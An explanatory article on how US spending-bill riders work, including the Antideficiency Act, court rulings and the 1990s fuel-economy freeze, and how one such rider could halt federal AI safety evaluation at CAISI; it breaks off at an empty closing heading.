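# How legislative riders could freeze AI safety regulation and research

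## What a legislative rider is and how it becomes law

A legislative rider is a policy clause that legislators attach to a bill on another subject, usually a bill that Congress can hardly avoid passing. The most common kind in the United States is a single sentence in a spending law that bars the use of the law's money for a named activity. Congress has used such sentences to stop agencies from writing safety rules, requiring disclosures and paying for research. The best-known example is the Dickey Amendment of 1996, and scholars still argue about how much federal research on gun violence it ended.

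One sentence in a spending law could stop an agency from studying or regulating artificial intelligence. The most exposed federal body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. It does AI evaluation, which means testing AI models for dangerous abilities, security flaws or unwanted behavior. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. The annual spending law for Commerce, Justice and science funds NIST, and members of Congress routinely add funding bans on other subjects to that law.

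Congress would face few procedural obstacles, since it would not have to abolish CAISI, amend a statute or hold a hearing. How much work would stop is harder to determine and depends largely on the rider's wording.

### Why some bills must pass

Congress governs agencies through two kinds of law. An authorizing law creates an agency or program and sets its duties. An appropriations act gives the agency money to spend, normally for one fiscal year, which runs from 1 October to 30 September. Both chambers wrote this separation into their rules in the mid-1800s because policy disputes were delaying funding, according to *Limitations in Appropriations Measures*, a guide by Congress's own research staff (Congressional Research Service, 2016). Funding bans are possible because Congress doesn't have to fund the activities it authorizes. An appropriations act can withhold all money for an activity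 while the law authorizing it remains unchanged.

Spending bills must pass because most agencies cannot operate without them. When Congress missed the deadline in 2025, much of the government closed for 43 days, the longest shutdown in US history (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). A president can sign or veto a bill only as a whole, so a clause that would lose a vote on its own can become law because Congress and the president don't want to shut down the government over it. The annual defense authorization bill can carry riders in a similar way, and because it is an authorizing law, it can also set new policy outright.

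### How a clause gets in

Legislators can add a rider to a bill in committee, on the floor of either chamber, or during the final negotiations between the two.

On 29 May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget proposed a rule that would change how agencies across the government award grants. Critics argued that it would replace merit with politics. Representative Rosa DeLauro, a Connecticut Democrat, sought to block the rule in committee. Her *Amendment to Labor, HHS, Education Appropriations Bill, Fiscal Year 2027* would add one sentence to the end of the bill, barring the use of money from that act or any other to issue the rule or a "substantially similar" one.

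Riders are harder to add by floor amendment, at least in the House. Members may offer a new funding ban only after the clerk has read the whole bill for amendment, and the majority leader can then end the amendment process with a motion that takes precedence over such amendments. In practice, the House usually sets the terms beforehand in a special rule, a resolution that governs debate on one bill. A special rule can limit amendments to a listed set. It can also adopt an amendment automatically, so members who vote for the rule are also voting for the rider.

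The clause that became law was added in the Senate. On 21 July the House voted 220 to 205 for a continuing resolution, a stopgap that extends earlier funding. That version did not mention grants. On 2 August Senate appropriators announced a bipartisan deal that included a block on the grants rule, according to Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026). The Senate passed the package 90 to 6, using an unrelated House bill on trade with Africa to carry it. The House accepted it 370 to 48 on 1 September, despite what Smith describes as some dissatisfaction with the Senate's changes. President Trump signed it the next day, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). This was one month after the Senate deal, and he signed even though the clause stopped his own budget office.

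### What a funding ban is, and what it is not

The grants clause in the stopgap is a rider that forbids the rule directly. Section 157 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) provides that the rule "shall not be issued or finalized" through 11 December 2026, whatever money might have paid for it. A funding ban, which lawyers call a limitation rider, instead bars the use of specified funds for an activity. DeLauro's amendment, aimed at the same rule, was a funding ban. People confuse funding bans with several other devices, and the differences determine what an agency can still do.

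A budget cut reduces an agency's total and usually lets its managers choose what to drop. A funding ban blocks spending on a particular activity and can leave the total unchanged. The Congressional Research Service gives an example from the agriculture bill for 2007. The House committee's report set aside $229,000 for dairy education in Iowa, and a floor amendment would have barred any spending on that activity. Had it passed, the department would have kept the $229,000 but could not have spent it on dairy education in Iowa. A senator's amendment against a catfish grading system would have both banned the work and cut $100,000 from the bill.

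Committee report language is the set of instructions in the document that accompanies a spending bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, for instance, gives "direction and specificity on the uses of funds". Agencies usually follow these instructions because the same committee will write next year's budget, but they have legal force only when the bill itself adopts them. For example, the House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), the House version of the 2027 Commerce-Justice-Science bill, directs $274.6 million of NIST's research money to the projects listed in a table in the committee's report.

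Spending bills sometimes also make permanent changes to statutes, which last until Congress amends them again. Section 582 of H.R. 8845, for example, would amend a 1996 act on Cuba by striking some of its words and inserting others. A funding ban leaves the statute as it was, so an agency may still have a legal duty but no money to perform it. Courts have had to resolve such conflicts.

A grant condition applies to recipients, who can refuse the money if they dislike the terms, but an agency cannot opt out of a funding ban. For example, H.R. 8845 would give Pacific states money for salmon recovery only if they contribute at least 33 percent of the federal amount themselves.

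### Reading a ban: which money, how long, which verbs

H.R. 8845 is a useful example for learning to read funding bans because its drafting varies so much between sections. The House committee reported it on 15 May 2026. Its clauses are still proposals, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) dated its own draft of the same bill 12 November. Three of the House sections, all about the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), show how much bans can differ.

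Section 525 is a narrow rider. It bars the use of money "made available by this Act" to move ATF's dog-training center out of Front Royal, Virginia. The ban covers only that action and does not apply to money from other laws. The same bill would give NIST's main research account $1 billion "to remain available until expended", which means the money does not expire when the fiscal year ends in September. An agency under a "this Act" ban may therefore still have money from earlier years that the ban does not cover.

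Section 543 closes most of that gap. It covers money from "this or any other Act", so ATF could not use money from another Act to pay for the forbidden work. The phrase is common. The White House (2026) used it in the government-wide provisions it proposed for 2027, including a ban on agencies pooling money for interagency councils that lack specific approval in law.

Section 543 targets a 2022 ATF rule on which gun parts count as a firearm. The section would bar ATF from using money to "implement, administer, apply, enforce, carry out, or defend" the rule. If the list omitted "enforce", inspectors could keep citing dealers under the rule, and if it omitted "defend", government lawyers could keep arguing for the rule in court. Section 546 of the same bill, which targets an attorney general's memorandum, does omit "defend". All six verbs concern an existing rule, so nothing in the list would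 stop ATF from studying gun parts or collecting data on them.

Other clauses block work at an earlier stage. Section 526 would bar NASA and the White House science office from spending money to "develop, design, plan, promulgate, implement, or execute" bilateral programs with China, except for activities that the agency certifies as safe after consulting the FBI. Unless the exception applied, an agency could not even draft a plan for such a program. A House amendment to the 1974 spending bill that covered NASA was broader, targeting anything that would "further in any way the research, development or construction" of a space shuttle. Congress did not enact that wording, and NASA built the shuttle, but the amendment shows what a member may propose. A clause modeled on section 543 would block a finished AI rule but still allow evaluation, while a clause that included "research" or "develop"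 could end the testing too.

Under Section 584, no funds "appropriated herein or hereafter" could go toward any new ATF user fee. "Herein" covers the bill's own money, and "hereafter" is an attempt to extend the ban to every later year. The standard manual on appropriations law, published by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), puts "words of futurity" such as "hereafter" first among the signs that a clause is permanent. The phrase "any other Act" widens the money covered but is a poor guide to how long a ban lasts. A 1912 ban on paying officials' dues in societies used that phrase without words of futurity, and more than thirty years later an official wrote to ask GAO whether the ban applied.

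Members of Congress drafted the widest clause in the bill, section 589, to protect themselves. Under it, the Justice Department could not use money from this act, any other act "or from any other source", this year or in any later year, to seize certain digital material from members.

### The rules against policy in spending bills

Both chambers have rules meant to keep policy out of appropriations. Clause 2 of House Rule XXI bars "legislative" provisions, which make or change law, from general appropriations bills and amendments to them. Clause 5 of House Rule XXII extends the bar to Senate amendments that House negotiators accept. Senate Rule XVI similarly restricts policy amendments.

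A properly drafted funding ban avoids these rules because it counts as a limit on money, not as a law about conduct. The distinction can depend on phrasing. In a debate on the fortifications bill for 1910, the chair of the House rejected an amendment requiring that all material be of American manufacture. The House then allowed a version that barred spending money on anything except goods of American manufacture. Over the following century, the precedents developed into a test, which the Congressional Research Service sets out. The clause must be phrased in the negative. It may cover only the money in the pending bill, only while that money is available, and it may not give officials new duties or new discretion.

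By that test, section 525 is in order and sections 543 and 584 are not. An amendment to the Interior bill for 1937 had two very similar faults. It would have denied salaries to teachers in Indian schools who advocated the program of the American Liberty League, a group opposed to the New Deal. The chair ruled it out of order because "hereafter" would have made it permanent and "any appropriation" covered money outside the bill.

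Such clauses survive because the rules against them apply only if a member objects by raising a point of order, and the House can vote beforehand to forbid the objection. For at least two decades before 2016, most appropriations bills came to the House floor under special rules that waived nearly all points of order. In the Senate, the sponsor of a policy amendment can defend it by claiming that it is germane to policy the House has already put in the bill. The Senate then decides by majority vote, and the Congressional Research Service considers that defense easy to win. No Senate rule bars policy from the final negotiated text. (Budget reconciliation bills, which need only a simple majority in the Senate, are subject to a separate and stricter rule, the Byrd rule.) Once enacted, a clause has the full force of law even if a single objection could have removed it.

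Riders worry people who think Congress had a reason to separate policymaking from spending. The law professor Neal Devins argued in 1987 that spending bills are a poor place to make policy because the process leaves little room to consider a question fully or spell out an answer. He accepted that riders are sometimes necessary. His objection applies especially to technical subjects such as AI evaluation, where a badly chosen verb in a rider could stop work that the sponsor never had in mind.

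### Why one-year clauses last, and when Congress uses them

Most funding bans expire with the fiscal year. Many are renewed because staff draft next year's bill from this year's text, and no one has to push for a clause that is already there. Stopgap funding bills can also extend bans. Section 101 of the continuing resolution now in force funds agencies at the 2026 rate and "under the authority and conditions" of the 2026 acts. For NIST, those are the conditions of the law that President Trump signed on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). Congress can drop a provision from a stopgap, but someone has to request its removal by number, as happened with three provisions of that law. Section 104 of the resolution also bars agencies from using the money to start any activity that had no funding the year before.

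Old riders also persist because of how spending laws are negotiated. Each side accepts something it dislikes to reach a deal, and a legislator who reopens one clause invites the others to reopen theirs.

Congress does not always renew riders, and many last only a year or two. In *Congressional Power over Executive Branch Policy Making* (2013), the political scientist Jason MacDonald searched the annual appropriations laws from 1989 to 2009 for the words "no" and "none" and read each result to see whether it blocked a regulation. He found 105 distinct riders that did. They lasted 4.88 years on average, but the median was only two years. A few lasted for decades, including one against a rule on eligibility for Indian health care, which ran from 1988 until at least 2009. The average is somewhat too low because some riders were still in force in 2009, when the study period ended.

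MacDonald then used a survival model, a statistical method that medical researchers also use, to study what ends a rider. When one party took both Congress and the White House after a period of divided government, riders from the divided period became 40 to 72 percent more likely to disappear, depending on how he specified the model. Continued division seemed to protect riders, but that result was weak and appeared only after he added control variables. The largest effect was for riders against the rules of independent commissions, which a president cannot easily direct. These riders were more than 80 percent less likely to lapse in a given year.

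In an earlier study, *Limitation Riders and Congressional Influence over Bureaucratic Policy Decisions*, MacDonald (2010) also argued that these riders give congressional majorities more control over agencies than scholars had recognized, and he found more riders against regulations under divided government. On this account, Congress uses funding bans when it disagrees with the president and cannot get its way by asking. A count of enacted riders misses some of their influence, because a proposed rider can change policy without taking effect. In 2001 the House voted to bar the Transportation Department from processing applications from Mexican trucking companies, and President Bush threatened a veto. Negotiators dropped the ban in exchange for safety standards written into law and $140 million for inspection stations.

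MacDonald's series ends in 2009, but the 2027 House bill, H.R. 8845, gives some idea of current practice. More than sixty of its 93 general provisions begin with the words "None of the funds". Only about ten of those target a regulation, and much of a committee bill does not survive negotiation, so these counts are not directly comparable with MacDonald's. None of the 93 provisions mentions artificial intelligence.

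The 2026 grants clause does not fit the theory well, because Republicans held the White House and both chambers when Congress blocked the budget office's rule. But a spending bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, more than Republicans had, so Democrats could ask for something in return for their votes. Disagreement between Congress and the president makes a rider more likely, but a minority party with enough votes to block a spending bill can sometimes get one without that disagreement.

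## What a funding ban forbids and what it leaves in force

When a funding ban leaves an agency with a legal duty but no money to perform it, the work stops, because almost everything an agency does costs money. This happened in a 1995 dispute over the California red-legged frog.

The Endangered Species Act gives the interior secretary a year to act on a proposal to protect a species. The Interior Department proposed listing the frog on 2 February 1994 and then missed the deadline. In April 1995 Congress passed a rider that took back $1.5 million of the money for such decisions and barred the department from using the rest to make any final decision that a species was threatened or endangered. The department could still move a species down from "endangered" to "threatened". Three weeks later the Environmental Defense Center, a nonprofit, sued over the missed deadline, and a district judge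 ordered a decision by 15 September.

In *Environmental Defense Center v. Bruce Babbitt* (1995), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the Interior Department had broken the law by not deciding on a listing under the Endangered Species Act. The rider had not repealed the duty to decide, but it prevented the department from performing that duty for now. Staff had finished the scientific studies, and only in-house review remained. But any use of "salaries, employees, paper, or buildings" to complete the listing would count as spending, which Congress had forbidden. The court postponed compliance until a reasonable time after Congress supplied the money.

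The ban also continued past the 1995 fiscal year. Two stopgap laws that autumn barred agencies from starting or resuming anything that had lacked funds in 1995, much as section 104 of the current continuing resolution does. The department listed the frog as threatened in May 1996, after the ban ended, and needed no new law because the old duty had stayed in force.

### What happens to staff who ignore a ban

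Federal employees obey funding bans largely because of the Antideficiency Act. Congress passed the first version in 1870, when departments kept overspending their budgets, and added criminal penalties in 1905. The Act forbids employees to spend, or commit the government to spend, more than the amount available in an appropriation. If Congress bars an agency from using its money for some activity, the amount available for that activity is zero, so spending anything on it violates the Act.

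Employees can't get around a funding ban by working for free, because the Act also bars agencies from accepting voluntary services, except in emergencies involving human life or property, according to the overview in GAO's *Antideficiency Act*. GAO also published a case in which a Consumer Product Safety Commission employee was suspended for three days for sending six emails from a work account while on furlough, the unpaid leave that agencies impose when funding lapses. The case didn't involve a rider, but it gives some idea of how severe the punishment usually is.

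The maximum penalties are much heavier. An agency can suspend an employee without pay or dismiss them. For a "knowing and willful" breach, *Antideficiency Act Background* gives a fine of up to $5,000, up to two years in prison, or both. Prosecutors appear never to have brought a case, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank that cites GAO. The think tank adds that the possibility of prosecution seems to improve compliance anyway, and quotes an Internal Revenue Service employee who testified that "we take it very seriously". If a ban is vague, a cautious agency lawyer has good reason to advise staff to avoid even lawful work that might seem to fall under it.

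The head of the agency must immediately report any breach to the president and Congress and send GAO a copy. If GAO finds a breach and the agency does not report it within a reasonable time, GAO informs Congress. GAO's opinions do not bind the executive branch, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, reads the Act more narrowly than GAO does.

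In 2007 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Environmental Protection Agency would violate a permanent statute by serving refreshments to outside guests at conferences, but would not violate the Antideficiency Act, because the statute was not part of the agency's appropriation. GAO's *Antideficiency Act* (2009), an opinion for Senate appropriators, rejected this distinction. It argued that money is not "available" for a use that any law forbids, whether or not that law is an appropriation. It pointed to a ban on Defense Department propaganda that Congress had repeated in yearly spending acts and then made permanent in a defense authorization law. Under the Justice Department's reading, the Defense Department would have had to report a breach of the temporary ban but not of the permanent one.

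The two offices agree that an agency breaches the Antideficiency Act when it violates a ban in the same spending act as the money, which is the usual case. They could disagree about a clause that covers funds from "any other Act". An agency that violated such a clause with money from a different law would still break the law, but the Justice Department might say that the agency had not breached the Antideficiency Act and did not have to report to Congress.

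### When a spending clause changes the law itself

Congress can also use a spending law to suspend or rewrite a statute, and the wording does not always make the difference obvious.

Under a 1922 law, soldiers received an allowance if they reenlisted within three months of discharge. A soldier named Dickerson reenlisted on 22 July 1938, the day after his discharge, and qualified for $75. A month earlier, Congress had said in an appropriations act that "no part of any appropriation" in that or any other act for the year could go toward the allowance, "notwithstanding" the 1922 law. The Court of Claims, which heard claims for money against the government, held that the clause restricted only the use of funds and that the government still owed him the $75.

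The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *United States v. Dickerson* (1940). For fiscal years 1934 to 1937, Congress had expressly "suspended" the allowance. It then switched to the "no part of any appropriation" wording, and the members in charge of the clause told their colleagues that it continued the earlier policy. The majority concluded that Congress had meant to suspend the right itself. Four justices would have ruled for Dickerson. Presiding officers in both chambers had ruled the clause out of order as legislation in an appropriation bill, but House and Senate negotiators then added it to a provision on rural electrification.

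Silence in a spending law does much less than an explicit funding ban. In the 1970s the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power and development corporation, had nearly finished the Tellico Dam when the government listed the snail darter, a fish, as endangered. Congress kept funding the dam. The appropriations committees wrote in their reports that the Endangered Species Act did not prevent its completion, and TVA argued that the continued funding amounted to repealing the Act for this dam.

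In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument. TVA had finished the dam, and the whole project had cost more than $110 million, but the ruling stopped it from closing the gate and flooding the fish's habitat. Courts are reluctant to find that one law repeals another by implication, and the majority held that this applies "with even greater force" to spending laws. It reasoned that legislators voting on a budget are entitled to assume the money will go to lawful purposes, since otherwise they would have to research the background of every program before each vote. The majority gave no legal weight to the committee reports, noting that the appropriations committees had no jurisdiction over endangered species and had held nothing like the hearings that preceded the Act.

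Congress then explicitly granted the exemption that TVA had asked the Court to infer. A House member attached it to a spending bill in June 1979 with few members present, according to EBSCO's *U.S. Supreme Court Protects the Snail Darter*. The Senate accepted it by 48 votes to 44, according to LCV's *Endangered Species* (1979). The resulting law, *Public Law 96-69* (1979), directed TVA to complete the dam notwithstanding the Endangered Species Act "or any other law".

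A later case tested how far Congress can go in a pending lawsuit. Environmental groups had sued over logging in the old-growth forests of Oregon and Washington, home of the northern spotted owl, and a judge had temporarily blocked 163 timber sales. Congress responded with a clause in the 1990 spending law for the Interior Department that set new limits on logging for one year. The clause identified the lawsuits by name and case number and declared that an agency that followed the new limits would satisfy the five older statutes at issue in them. The Ninth Circuit struck the clause down because it seemed to tell judges how to decide particular cases.

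In *Robertson v. Seattle Audubon Society* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower court, reasoning that Congress had replaced the legal standards for timber sales and left judges to decide whether any given sale met the new ones. The Court confirmed that Congress may amend substantive law in a spending act "as long as it does so clearly".

A 2011 rider went further than the owl clause. It ordered the interior secretary to reissue a rule removing federal protection from gray wolves in the Rocky Mountains, regardless of other laws, and barred courts from reviewing the reissued rule. The district judge in *Alliance for the Wild Rockies et al v. Salazar et al* wrote that he would have held the rider unconstitutional if precedent had allowed it. Perkins Coie's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Removal Of Endangered Species Act Protections for Gray Wolves* (2012) reports that the appeals court let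 the rider stand.

### Who can take a breach to court

GAO can report a breach of a funding ban, but only a court can order the agency to stop, and someone with a personal stake has to ask the court to do so. Criminal defendants have such a stake, so their cases have produced the most detailed rulings on how to read a ban.

Federal law prohibits marijuana, while many states permit its medical use. In December 2014 Congress barred the Justice Department from using its funds to prevent listed states from "implementing their own State laws" authorizing medical marijuana. Defendants in ten consolidated appeals argued that the ban made their prosecutions illegal. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that they could ask a judge to stop the spending. The court reasoned that the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation, and that defendants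 may object when the government prosecutes them without one.

The court then had to decide what the rider covered. The Justice Department argued that it barred only legal action against the states themselves, because prosecuting individuals did not "prevent" a state from doing anything. The judges disagreed because a state that permits an activity promises not to punish people for it, and federal prosecution defeats that promise. The defendants argued that the ban protected anyone with a state license, even if they had broken some of the state's conditions. The judges rejected that too, because Congress had written "laws that authorize" and not "laws that regulate". They held that the ban protected only people who had strictly complied with state law.

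Both sides had quoted members of Congress on the rider's purpose, but the judges refused to consider those statements. They called it a fundamental principle that only the text of an appropriations rider counts. In *Dickerson*, by contrast, the majority used speeches by the clause's sponsors to interpret it. Under the newer approach, a sponsor's assurance that a ban is narrow has no legal value if the words are broad. Courts have also had to decide what Congress meant by "research" in a ban on funding embryo research.

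A defendant who successfully invokes the marijuana rider has the prosecution paused but is not acquitted. The Ninth Circuit warned that federal law still prohibited marijuana and that the government could prosecute for up to five years after an offense if Congress restored the money. In *United States v. Pisarski* (2020), two defendants proved that they had strictly complied with California law, and the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that stopped spending on their case until a future spending law allowed it. The House Appropriations Committee kept the rider in its 2027 bill, H.R. 8845, as section 531.

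A ban on funding AI evaluation would give opponents of federal testing more power in court than its supporters. A developer facing an unwanted federal test might be able to sue to enforce the ban. People who wanted the testing to continue, like the frog's defenders, could at best win a ruling that some legal duty still existed but did not have to be carried out until money was available.

### Limits in the Constitution

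Congress cannot use a spending law to do something the Constitution forbids. In 1943 Representative Martin Dies, who chaired a committee investigating "subversives", attacked 39 federal employees by name in a speech. The House held secret hearings that excluded the employees' lawyers, then voted to cut off the pay of three of them, Goodwin Watson, William Dodd and Robert Morss Lovett. The ban barred paying them from any present or future appropriation, except for jury or military service, unless the president reappointed them with the Senate's consent. Their agencies kept them working without pay, and they sued for their wages.

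In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an appropriations clause that cut off the pay of three named federal employees. Counsel for Congress argued that its power over appropriations was complete and that no court could review how it used that power. The Court held that it could review the clause and that the clause was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes particular people without a trial. *United States v. Brown* (1965) confirmed that the rule also protects people whom a law identifies by description. Congress could not strip a named AI scientist of pay as punishment for their opinions, but *Lovett* would not stop it from defunding the scientist's project, because the rule protects people and not programs.

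Freedom of speech also limits the conditions Congress can attach to funding. In *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a law that forbade public broadcasting stations to air editorials if they took federal grants. A station that received one percent of its income from the government could not editorialize even with the other 99 percent, because the law gave it no way to separate its federal money and editorialize with the rest.

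In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) the Court, again by five to four, upheld health department rules against abortion counseling in the clinics the department funded. A 1970 law bars the use of federal family planning money in programs where abortion is a method of family planning. The majority held that the government may pay for one activity and decline to pay for another. The clinics' owners remained free to offer abortion counseling in a separate program with other money. The Court also cautioned that the government has less freedom to control speech through grants to universities, though it did not have to apply that point in *Rust*.

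*Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001) is the closest of the four to an ordinary rider, because it concerned a restriction in a 1996 spending law that barred lawyers at federally funded legal aid offices from challenging welfare laws. Five justices struck the restriction down, reasoning that the program paid lawyers to speak for their clients, not for the government, and that preventing them from raising valid arguments would distort the work of the courts. The ruling left Congress free to decide which kinds of case to fund.

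The Court stated the dividing line most directly in *AID v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had required groups that took federal money to fight HIV to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court held that Congress may define what its program pays for, but may not use the money to control what a recipient says outside the program. A separate ban on using the grants to promote prostitution stayed in force. In 2020 the Court ruled that the groups' foreign affiliates could not claim the same protection because they were foreign organizations operating abroad.

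These cases would give a university some protection if Congress turned against AI safety research. Congress could refuse to pay for the research, as in *Rust*, but it would have a much harder time forbidding a university with federal grants to do the work with private money or to publish the results. Federal evaluators would have no such protection for their own program, because they are doing the government's work and speaking for it when they test models and publish reports.

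### Democratic control or lawmaking without deliberation

Even with these limits, the objection remains that Congress should not make policy through riders at all. Legal scholars disagree about how serious that objection is.

Defenders of riders can cite the Constitution's rule that public money may be spent only under an appropriation made by law. Kate Stith's *Congress' Power of the Purse* (*Yale Law Journal*, 1988) argues that this rule gives Congress a duty as well as a power. On her account, an agency has no authority to carry out an activity that Congress has not funded, so a ban takes away nothing the agency was entitled to. Defenders can also point out that a rider must pass both chambers and go to the president like any other law, while the officials it restrains are unelected.

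Critics reply that this describes the form of lawmaking, not what actually happens. The cases offer plenty of support for Neal Devins's complaint that spending bills leave little room to consider a question. Judge John Noonan, concurring in *Mount Graham Coalition v. Thomas*, described a 1996 rider about a telescope on an Arizona mountain as "unpreceded by hearings or committee report". The House passed it a year and a day after his own court upheld an order against the construction. Sandra Zellmer, writing in 1997 after a wave of riders against environmental programs, went further than Devins and called the practice a constitutional crisis. She argued that it damages the integrity of the legislative process, in part because a president cannot veto a rider without vetoing the whole bill.

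The history of the *Lovett* clause suggests that Zellmer's point about the veto is stronger than the complaint about debate. The House debated the clause for several days, and some members bitterly attacked it as unconstitutional and unwise. The Senate voted 69 to 0 against a version of the bill that included it, but gave in after the fifth round of negotiations because the House refused to pass any version without it. President Roosevelt said the clause was unconstitutional but signed the bill because the war effort needed the money.

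Defenders can also answer that most bans expire after a year, so a mistake may not last, though Congress renews many of them without a separate vote. Courts have mostly stayed out of this argument. In the cases above, judges struck down spending clauses for punishing people or restricting speech, never for passing without enough debate. The Supreme Court has responded to hasty riders mainly by requiring clear wording before it will find that a spending law changed another statute. This makes accidental repeals less likely, but it does not stop a clearly worded funding ban.

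Zachary Price's 2018 article, *Funding Restrictions and Separation of Powers*, takes a middle position. It distinguishes powers that depend on public resources, such as law enforcement, from powers that the president can exercise without them, such as granting pardons. Price argued that Congress may deny money for the first kind as it likes, but may not use its control of money to dictate how the president uses the second. The Justice Department has raised a related objection to the ban on science cooperation with China, citing the president's power over diplomacy, although GAO still found that a White House office had breached the ban. Price's distinction would not help CAISI much, because testing AI models takes staff, computing power and contracts, which Congress may decline to fund.

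## Riders that stop agencies from writing rules: fuel economy and workplace injuries

A rulemaking freeze is a funding ban that leaves an agency's legal duty in place but forbids it to prepare, propose or issue a rule. Congress has also frozen disclosure rules, but the most fully documented cases are two safety and energy disputes from the 1990s. One freeze kept the fuel economy standard for pickups, minivans and sport utility vehicles (SUVs) unchanged for nine model years. The other delayed a rule on workplace injuries until a new Congress and a new president could repeal it.

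### The fuel economy freeze

The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 requires each manufacturer's new vehicles to average at least a minimum number of miles per gallon. Congress itself set the standard for cars, at 27.5 from 1985. The Transportation Department must set a "maximum feasible" standard for light trucks, including pickups, minivans and SUVs, for every model year, at least 18 months ahead. The department gives this job to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

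Bamberger (2003) explains in *Automobile and Light Truck Fuel Economy* that NHTSA usually set truck standards so late that it could do little more than ratify the manufacturers' own plans. In April 1994 the agency tried to change this by asking for comments on standards for 1998 to 2006. Republicans won control of Congress that November, and the transportation spending law for fiscal year 1996 barred the use of its funds to "prepare, propose, or promulgate" any fuel economy standard that differed from the existing ones. Congress repeated the clause every year through fiscal year 2001.

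NHTSA still had a legal duty to issue a truck standard each year, but it concluded that it could lawfully issue only the previous year's number, 20.7 miles per gallon. For model year 1998 it published a proposal and took comments, but it did not finish working out what manufacturers could achieve. For 1999 it skipped the proposal as well. NHTSA reasoned in *Light Truck Average Fuel Economy Standard, Model Year 1999* (1997) that public comment would be "superfluous" when it could not choose any other number. It followed the same procedure for the next four model years.

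GAO, Congress's auditor, thought NHTSA had given up more than the ban required. In *Light Truck Average Fuel Economy Standard for Model Year 1998* (1996), it accepted that the ban's wording supported the choice of 20.7 mpg, but questioned whether the ban excused the agency from the analysis that the 1975 law required. That analysis might have shown that a lower standard was right, and the ban arguably allowed the agency to return to a lower standard from an earlier year.

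Most of the harm came from the word "prepare." The clause did not mention research, but preparing a fuel economy standard mainly means finding out what manufacturers could achieve and at what cost. When the ban ended, NHTSA wrote in the Federal Register (2002) that it had not been able to lay "the factual or analytical foundation" for new standards. The agency could apparently continue research for other purposes. Before the ban ended, Jeffrey Runge, then the head of NHTSA, testified that the agency was updating its research on vehicle weight and traffic deaths, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Reform* (2005).

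### How the freeze ended

In September 1999 a group of senators asked the Senate to oppose the House's ban in that year's negotiations, but they lost, 55 to 40. A year later Congress renewed the ban but also commissioned a study of the fuel economy program from the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy delivered the study in July 2001. Norman Mineta, President Bush's transportation secretary, asked Congress that summer to lift the ban immediately. Congress instead let it lapse by leaving it out of the next spending law, which took effect on 18 December 2001.

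By then NHTSA had less than four months to set the truck standard for model year 2004. NHTSA (2002) proposed 20.7 again, explaining that it had not had time to study any other level. The new spending law also gave the agency no money for the analysis it needed, according to Runge's testimony. NHTSA's *Light Truck Average Fuel Economy Standards Model Years 2005–2007* (2003) made the first increase in April 2003, raising the standard to 21.0 for 2005 and, in two further steps, to 22.2 for 2007. The first trucks subject to a higher standard therefore went on sale nearly three years after the ban ended.

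NHTSA's loss of expertise lasted longer. The agency told GAO that it had lost specialist staff because of the ban and did not begin hiring more automotive engineers until the summer of 2009, according to GAO's *Vehicle Fuel Economy* (2010). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was not under the ban and kept its engineers and vehicle laboratory. When the two agencies wrote joint standards in 2009, EPA supplied three new studies of technology and costs, two of them worth about $1 million each. The ban does not explain all of the difference. NHTSA is mainly a safety agency, and GAO did not expect it to match EPA's knowledge of engines. NHTSA also issued higher truck standards in 2003 and 2006, before it began hiring more engineers.

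The car standard stayed at 27.5 miles per gallon until model year 2011. In 2007, GAO blamed this partly on the ban and partly on NHTSA's wish to redesign the program before raising the standard, since a higher standard under the old design might have made cars less safe.

### How much fuel the freeze cost

The best-known figure from this debate comes from a 2002 report by the National Research Council, which carried out the Academy's study. The council estimated that the United States would have been using about 2.8 million more barrels of oil a day if fuel economy had not improved since the 1970s. That estimate covers gains made before the ban, including some that high fuel prices encouraged. The report did not estimate the losses caused by the ban itself.

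The ban's effect on fuel economy depends on what NHTSA would have done without it, which can be estimated in several ways. If NHTSA had kept raising the truck standard at its earlier pace, the loss was small. The standard rose from 20.2 mpg in 1992 to 20.7 in 1996, and at that rate it would have reached about 21.7 by 2004. Manufacturers were already averaging between 20.9 and 21.3 without any increase in the standard.

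Senator Dianne Feinstein of California, who supported higher standards, estimated in the 1999 Senate debate that holding SUVs and other light trucks to the car standard would save another million barrels of oil a day (Congressional Record, *Department of Transportation and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 1999). But a standard covers only new vehicles, so a saving of that size would have taken many years, and nobody knows whether NHTSA would have found the car standard feasible for trucks.

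Later increases suggest something in between. NHTSA's *Study of Feasibility and Effects of Reducing Use of Fuel for Automobiles* (2006) put the savings from its standards for model years 2005 to 2011 at 14.3 billion gallons over the vehicles' lifetimes, or about 40 days of US gasoline use at the 1999 rate. The freeze also prevented increases for seven model years, 1998 to 2004. The savings from those years might have been of a similar order, but only if NHTSA had set comparable standards when gasoline was cheap and buyers cared little about fuel economy.

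The National Research Council calculated how far manufacturers could improve the fuel economy of a midsize SUV, which then averaged 21 miles per gallon, before the extra technology cost more than the fuel it saved. The answer was 22.7 miles per gallon if buyers counted only three years of fuel savings, and 28 if they counted all 14 years of the vehicle's life. The council stressed that these figures were not recommended standards, since buyers might prefer to spend the money on faster acceleration or more towing power.

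### The case for the ban

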